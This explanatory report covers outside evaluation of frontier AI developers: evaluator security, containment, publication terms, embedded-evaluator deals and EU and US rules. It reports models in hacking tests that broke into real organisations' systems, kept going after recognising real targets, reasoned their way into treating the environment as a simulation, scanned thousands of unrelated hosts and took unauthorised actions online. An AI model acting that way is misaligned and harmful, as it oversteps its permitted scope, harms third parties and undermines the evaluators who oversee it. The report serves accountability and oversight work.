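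New METR employees practise answering awkward questions in a mock interview. Even a truthful, harmless-sounding answer can leak information. For example, if staff regularly denied having access to certain models, refusing to comment on another would suggest that they had access to that one. METR also warns staff about calendar entries visible on meeting-room displays and about betting in prediction markets on subjects they have inside knowledge of.

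METR requires a physical security key or similar device to log in, restricts most services to approved computers and controls which programs those computers can run. Software scans the logs for signs of a break-in and escalates any alert left unresolved for 12 hours. METR has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an outside auditor checked the design of its security controls at one point in time. It also arranges security tests and audits at least once a year.

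These precautions prevent colleagues outside a project from reading its transcripts, so fewer people can notice a mistake. They also cost money, which makes it harder for a small university group to qualify for deep access. Hurel and colleagues suggest requiring a security assessment of every evaluator before access begins. That would protect developers, but it could shrink an already small pool of evaluators unless somebody helped smaller groups pay for the assessment.

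### Keeping the model inside the test

Hurel and colleagues focused on people who steal, tamper or make mistakes, and largely set aside misbehaviour by the model. Two months after they published, a series of disclosures showed why evaluators also need containment, which means testing a model in an environment where it can't reach real systems. Containment matters most when evaluators measure hacking ability, because they usually want the model's safety classifiers turned off.

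After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own hacking-test runs in which a Claude model could have had internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which models broke into the systems of a total of three real organisations. Each model was looking for a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. The test environments belonged to Irregular, the private evaluator. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

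| Model | How it came to attack a real organisation | How it reacted to signs that it was on the real internet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | The fictional company shared its name with a real website | Recognised that the system was real but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran | Considered the possibility, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation |
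| Internal research model, one run | It could not reach its assigned target, so it scanned about 9,000 others | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 behaved worse when it suspected a test, whereas evaluators usually worry that a model will behave better. It reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but took the computers' date, 2026, as evidence that someone had staged the whole environment.

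Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm's engineers chose the fictional company's name without realising that it matched a real domain. Models from several of Irregular's customers attacked this domain. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the incidents at Meta and OpenAI involved the same vendor as Anthropic's.

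Irregular attributed all the later disclosures to the same issue in a single evaluation scenario, and did not say how many attacks there were in total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of making several compromises sound like one, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). He has a point, because Anthropic's three incidents took place in three different scenarios. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that by September, after a much larger search of about 481 million transcripts, Anthropic had identified four evaluations in which its models reached the open internet, all built by the same partner.

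### Why nobody noticed

The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, about three months before the company found it. Anthropic began searching two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic's answers gave no sign that its own systems would ever have caught the problem. The two affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

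Reading a sample of transcripts would probably have missed the attacks. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so reviewers who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had a 4% chance of finding any of them. For a 95% chance, they would have had to read about 55,000. Automated monitoring is also difficult, because a hacking test is full of behaviour that security software would normally flag. Irregular adds that the real attacks usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of steps.

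Checking the network would have been much easier. If an environment is supposed to have no internet access, any connection to an outside address is a fault, whatever the model is using it for. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner.

Time pressure may have made such checks harder, though Irregular doesn't blame its schedule for the failure. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models, which leaves little time to inspect its environments again before each round of tests.

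Both companies contributed to the failure. Irregular ran an environment with an open route to the internet and picked a name that belonged to someone else. Anthropic switched off its usual safeguards, told the models something false about their environment and set no limits on where they could search. Anthropic wrote that both companies could have prevented the incidents, but that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a reasonable rule for a developer, because the developer decides whether a model runs without safeguards and can require proof of containment first.

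In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But in September it wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A sealed environment would have prevented the damage, but it would not have changed how readily Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real target.

### What changed in testing

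Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July. On 31 August, it confirmed that testing would resume, with new rules for outside testers and 150 product engineers temporarily working mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The company also added real-time monitoring and more secure test environments, eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports. Poor containment can make evaluators lose access altogether, including those who had nothing to do with the failure.

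Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and said it would document each test's set-up more clearly with its customers. It also plans to recheck fictional names before every run, since somebody can register a matching domain after the engineers choose a name.

Anthropic now runs a test based on the accident before releasing a model. It gives the model a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that has no solution within the permitted targets, and checks whether the model looks for one elsewhere.

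Clearer instructions should also help. In AISI's supply-chain tests, adding one sentence about scope prevented most but not all of GPT-6 Astra's attacks, so instructions can't replace a barrier that works whatever the model does.

Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a model without it may seem less dangerous than it is. But in one test, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Evaluators can allow connections only to an approved list of addresses, or have another model simulate the outside world, as AISI did in its later tests of GPT-6 Astra. Simulation keeps real organisations safe, but a model may doubt that its surroundings are real, as GPT-6 Astra often did.

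## Who sets the terms: contracts, publication rights and law

When a developer gives outside evaluators access to more than the public product, a contract usually sets the conditions. These terms can affect what the public learns as much as the quality of the testing does. A developer that chooses its own evaluator can avoid a demanding one, and if it also pays the evaluator, the evaluator has a financial reason not to displease it. A right to edit or redact the report lets the developer remove unwelcome evidence, and a right to withdraw lets it end an assessment that is going badly.

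A developer may have some of these powers without the others. METR took no payment for its September 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could review and edit the published summary before METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Readers cannot tell which sentences, if any, Anthropic changed.

### The terms of METR's pilot

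METR disclosed the terms of its early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in unusual detail. The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement because earlier agreements required it to submit some reports for approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and, in response to their comments, made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

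Each company could also leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Silent withdrawals could mislead readers. Suppose a quarter of companies would receive a seriously embarrassing result, and four in five of those would withdraw. Only about 6% of the companies left in the report would have such a result, and readers would not know that any had withdrawn. The four named companies stayed in METR's pilot, but under these terms the public could not learn whether a fifth had started and then left.

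The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so it did not mention the removal of several interesting details that supported its main claims.

METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships with the companies had influenced the project. This need was one reason METR offered the silent exit, and it made METR slower to contest redactions. In some cases METR left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. An evaluator with no such relationships to protect might also have left out a weak claim, but it might have looked for better evidence.

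METR stood by its conclusions and wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. The concessions were probably reasonable in a first attempt, since no law obliged any of the four companies to take part. They would be much harder to justify in a regular assessment that the public was meant to rely on.

### Two investigations at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack faced the same pressure. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received the more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Under a fixed two-day contract, they would have had to publish without those transcripts or not publish at all.

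METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing important to their conclusions was removed, apart from the information OpenAI redacted. But they acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their decisions about drafting and redactions.

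The two organisations worked under stricter terms when they tested OpenAI's monitoring that summer. OpenAI accompanied their two researchers on site and supplied devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI could redact the summary and that the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

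The right to disclose redactions can make a report that shows no serious problem much more reassuring. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an assessment will find evidence of a serious problem, and the developer would redact that evidence 70% of the time. If the evaluators can't mention redactions, there is still a 14.9% chance that they found such evidence when their report contains none. If they would flag four out of five of these redactions, the chance falls to 3.4% when the report contains neither the evidence nor a flag.

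### The dispute over who controls publication

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his September essay on slowing AI development that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". On 22 September it published four areas it wanted outsiders to examine and seven principles for their work. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle is that developers should get time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

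Such a delay is standard practice in computer security, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. It makes more sense for a vulnerability in a monitoring system than for a finding that a company broke its own safety policy, because a fix can't undo the violation.

In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately been seeking much more control. Two people familiar with the talks said that as recently as 5 October, the companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that outsiders working inside one developer could carry trade secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One of the two people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

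Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

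Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, a common clause in the technology industry. Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential. A company with such a clause can therefore truthfully say that evaluators don't need its approval for their conclusions, while still deciding which of the supporting evidence they can publish.

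Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. METR's account of its pilot supports her claim. METR describes no threat from any company, but it knew it would need to be invited back.

### Anthropic's three tiers

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a system with three levels of access that Anthropic announced on 15 October.

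| Tier | What evaluators receive | Publication | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly | None |
| 3 | Access similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. After the review, Anthropic would consider giving SecureBio more access and greater publication rights. Anthropic was also in talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

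Under this arrangement, evaluators with the shortest record at Anthropic have the least freedom to criticise it. Anthropic says new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a working relationship. That could justify letting the company check a draft for errors and secrets, but a right of approval also lets it block an accurate report. The approval right also gives a new evaluator who hopes for promotion to tier 2 a reason to please the company.

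Anthropic also gives METR's six embedded employees company hardware and office space. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question these redactions in public without revealing what they cover. These terms are considerably better for METR than those of its separate assessment of research acceleration, in which Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

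Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Customer data is private for obvious reasons, and few evaluators need it to judge a model. Withholding the architecture is harder to justify, because it affects how much a model can reason without writing anything down. Even evaluators with the same access as an employee may have to rely on what the company tells them about this.

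### METR's own proposal

A day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published the terms it wanted. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. The proposal, which METR presents as a way to inform the public better about the risk of losing control of AI, has three parts:

- **Alignment.** Evaluators would analyse incidents inside the company and ask whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misbehaviour.
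- **Control.** They would ask whether the company's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- **Acceleration of research.** They would measure how much AI is speeding up the growth of the company's capabilities.

The first two questions require incident records, training history and details of the company's monitoring, and the third requires years of internal data. A company could not answer any of them by handing over a finished model. The proposal would therefore move most of the negotiation from model access to non-public information, where companies worry most about trade secrets.

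### Money and other business

In September, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. Anthropic said it was doing so because the work is urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from governments or a pooled fund.

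Accenture has other reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell AI services to other firms. Accenture promised to train about 30,000 staff on Anthropic's Claude models and to give tens of thousands of developers Claude Code, a programming tool. A damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales as well as Anthropic's.

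On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence should mean. By mid-October it had more than 200 signatures. The signatories asked that AI companies not own, govern or do other significant business with the organisations that evaluate them, or reward those organisations based on their findings. They also wanted evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

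Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. Direct payment from Anthropic doesn't by itself break the condition on rewards, since a fixed fee need not depend on the result. Accenture does bring practical knowledge of how large organisations use AI. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that the deal is not exclusive, so Anthropic can use other evaluators and Accenture can evaluate other developers. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust their reports. When Anthropic announced the deal, the two sides were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings. Those terms will show more about Faculty's independence than either company's assurances.

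METR uses its own funds for its work at Anthropic and accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. Companies give it model access and tokens, which it uses for both research and evaluations. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but others can remain because many experts in the field know one another.

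### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees, who find the records, explain them and sometimes point out what is missing. Around the beginning of October OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni said he had also worked on it.

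KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, sets out the accounts of the three, who said OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She had once needed the access for her work and, by her account, could not get the IT department to remove it.

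OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and called the matter a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once, and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in their open letter, which urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators.

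The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not described the violations in detail, and the three former employees may not know everything the company considered. Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those outsiders had no more evidence than anyone else.

Whatever the reason, the dismissals can make other employees more cautious. Suppose ten people know about a problem and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator then has an 89% chance of hearing about it. If fear lowers each person's chance to 5%, the evaluator's falls to 40%. Written rules on what employees may share with evaluators would protect both sides, because employees would know what they could say and the company could point to a specific breach.

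### What OpenAI agreed in November

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. It can sample checkpoints from the run and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

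Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internal activity of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

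Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. From early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, and read the models' raw chains of thought. The staff can also read selected tests, many transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

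Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model, so if Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, the public would not hear about it from Transluce. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. This means someone outside OpenAI's management sees the full evidence, though the committee is still part of OpenAI's structure.

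Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumours but gives OpenAI some control over testimony against it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

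The table compares the publication terms of five projects.

| Project | What the developer can keep from the public | What evaluators can disclose about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, February to March 2026 | Each company's non-public information | METR noted only those it judged highly relevant |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, July to August 2026 | Everything except a broad summary, which OpenAI could also redact | Nothing, independently of OpenAI |
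| METR embedded at Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Narrowly defined material | METR can question them publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | Confidential information and unconfirmed statements by staff | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Transluce can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

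Critics argued that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time.

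Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks the programme is worthwhile but notes that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House accord and left out Altman's pledge, and he fears this omission is a step back. The rule on unapproved employees is the most serious weakness, because someone who wanted to report a problem privately would have to do so with the company's knowledge, only weeks after the dismissals.

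### Standards for the terms and for the result

Evaluators have begun to write standards so that they don't have to negotiate every condition from scratch. AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR's staff contributed to the standard. Transluce has promised to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, which would let readers compare them with those of other evaluations documented the same way.

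The AI Assurance Levels proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* concern how much confidence a finished audit deserves. An evaluator with complete control over its report would be independent in AEF-1's sense, but its work would provide little assurance if it had only tested one public model for a week. Another evaluator might have deep access for months and then be unable to publish what it found.

As a rough comparison, Transluce's pilot is closest to AAL-1, an audit of one system over a few weeks, although Transluce will see more internal material than that level requires. Apollo's four months of access to training data, internal results and some researchers are closer to AAL-2. Neither can reach AAL-3, which is meant to catch deliberate deception by the company, because OpenAI decides which records and employees they can consult. METR's position inside Anthropic is nearer to AAL-3, but a team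 of six with limits on the subjects it can examine can't rule out a determined attempt to hide something.

### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers will never get a contract of this kind. They can test public products, but this may break the terms of service, which commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A researcher who tests these safeguards could lose their account or, in the worst case, face a claim under computer-crime or copyright law.

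*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for that work. To distinguish researchers from attackers, companies could let universities or other trusted bodies vet applicants, or offer a fair way to appeal suspensions.

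Companies reasonably worry about safe harbours, because a malicious user and a researcher can send exactly the same prompts. Vetting and disclosure rules reduce this problem but don't remove it. A safe harbour also doesn't give researchers deeper access. It lets more people run black-box tests, which increases the variety of attacks tried, but the results still have the limits of black-box evidence.

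The European Union's Code of Practice contains a version of this protection. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They also have to follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. The promise covers evaluators who receive access under the company's published criteria, so it may not protect someone using an ordinary customer account.

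### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Code is voluntary, but it gives signatories a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code that year, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined.

Signatories promise to have qualified outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they look early for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. The second exemption matters because so few organisations are qualified.

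The Code asks for teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular danger. They should have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to spot software bugs or refusals that artificially lower a score. The Code suggests 20 business days for most evaluations and asks for access adequate for the purpose, which may include a version of the model with few safeguards, as well as its activations and gradients. It doesn't define what is adequate in each case, a gap the AL1 to AL3 levels are meant to fill.

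Signatories also promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after a model's release. This access covers the most capable public version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chains of thought of both where they exist. The same exception applies to models at least as safe as one already assessed. A developer that follows this part of the Code would give evaluators considerably more access than an ordinary customer gets, but only once the model is on the market.

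### When a government can demand access

The AI Act gives the European Commission a power that no private evaluator has. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the provider complies with the Act when the documents it has supplied aren't enough. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include refusing access for an evaluation.

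An expert appointed this way doesn't need the company's goodwill to finish the job, so the pressures METR described should be much weaker. The Commission still has to find people who can do the work. It also has to protect trade secrets, so legal access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence.

In the United States, giving evaluators access was still mostly voluntary for developers at the end of 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes auditing requirements as slowly taking shape in state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress, while company policy still determined what organisations like METR could see. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any.

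| Rule | Who gets access | To what | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office or experts it appoints | The model, by API or other means, including source code | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Code of Practice, before release | Qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions | Whatever model access and information are adequate for the test | Published in July 2025, for companies that sign |
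| Code of Practice, after release | An adequate number of independent evaluators | The public version, the version with fewest safeguards, and their chains of thought | Published in July 2025, for companies that sign |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | Only a public statement of how far outsiders were involved | 1 January 2026 |
| White House accord | Independent evaluators, not further defined | Not specified | Signed in late September 2026 |

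Courts and regulators can also demand evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and, by the state's count, about 80 such incidents. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but they go first to lawyers, usually long after the events and often under a confidentiality order.

The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by President Trump and leading AI executives, includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but doesn't specify how companies should carry it out. It sets no required level of access, minimum duration or right to publish, so almost any outside assessment could count. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". OpenAI cites its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord.
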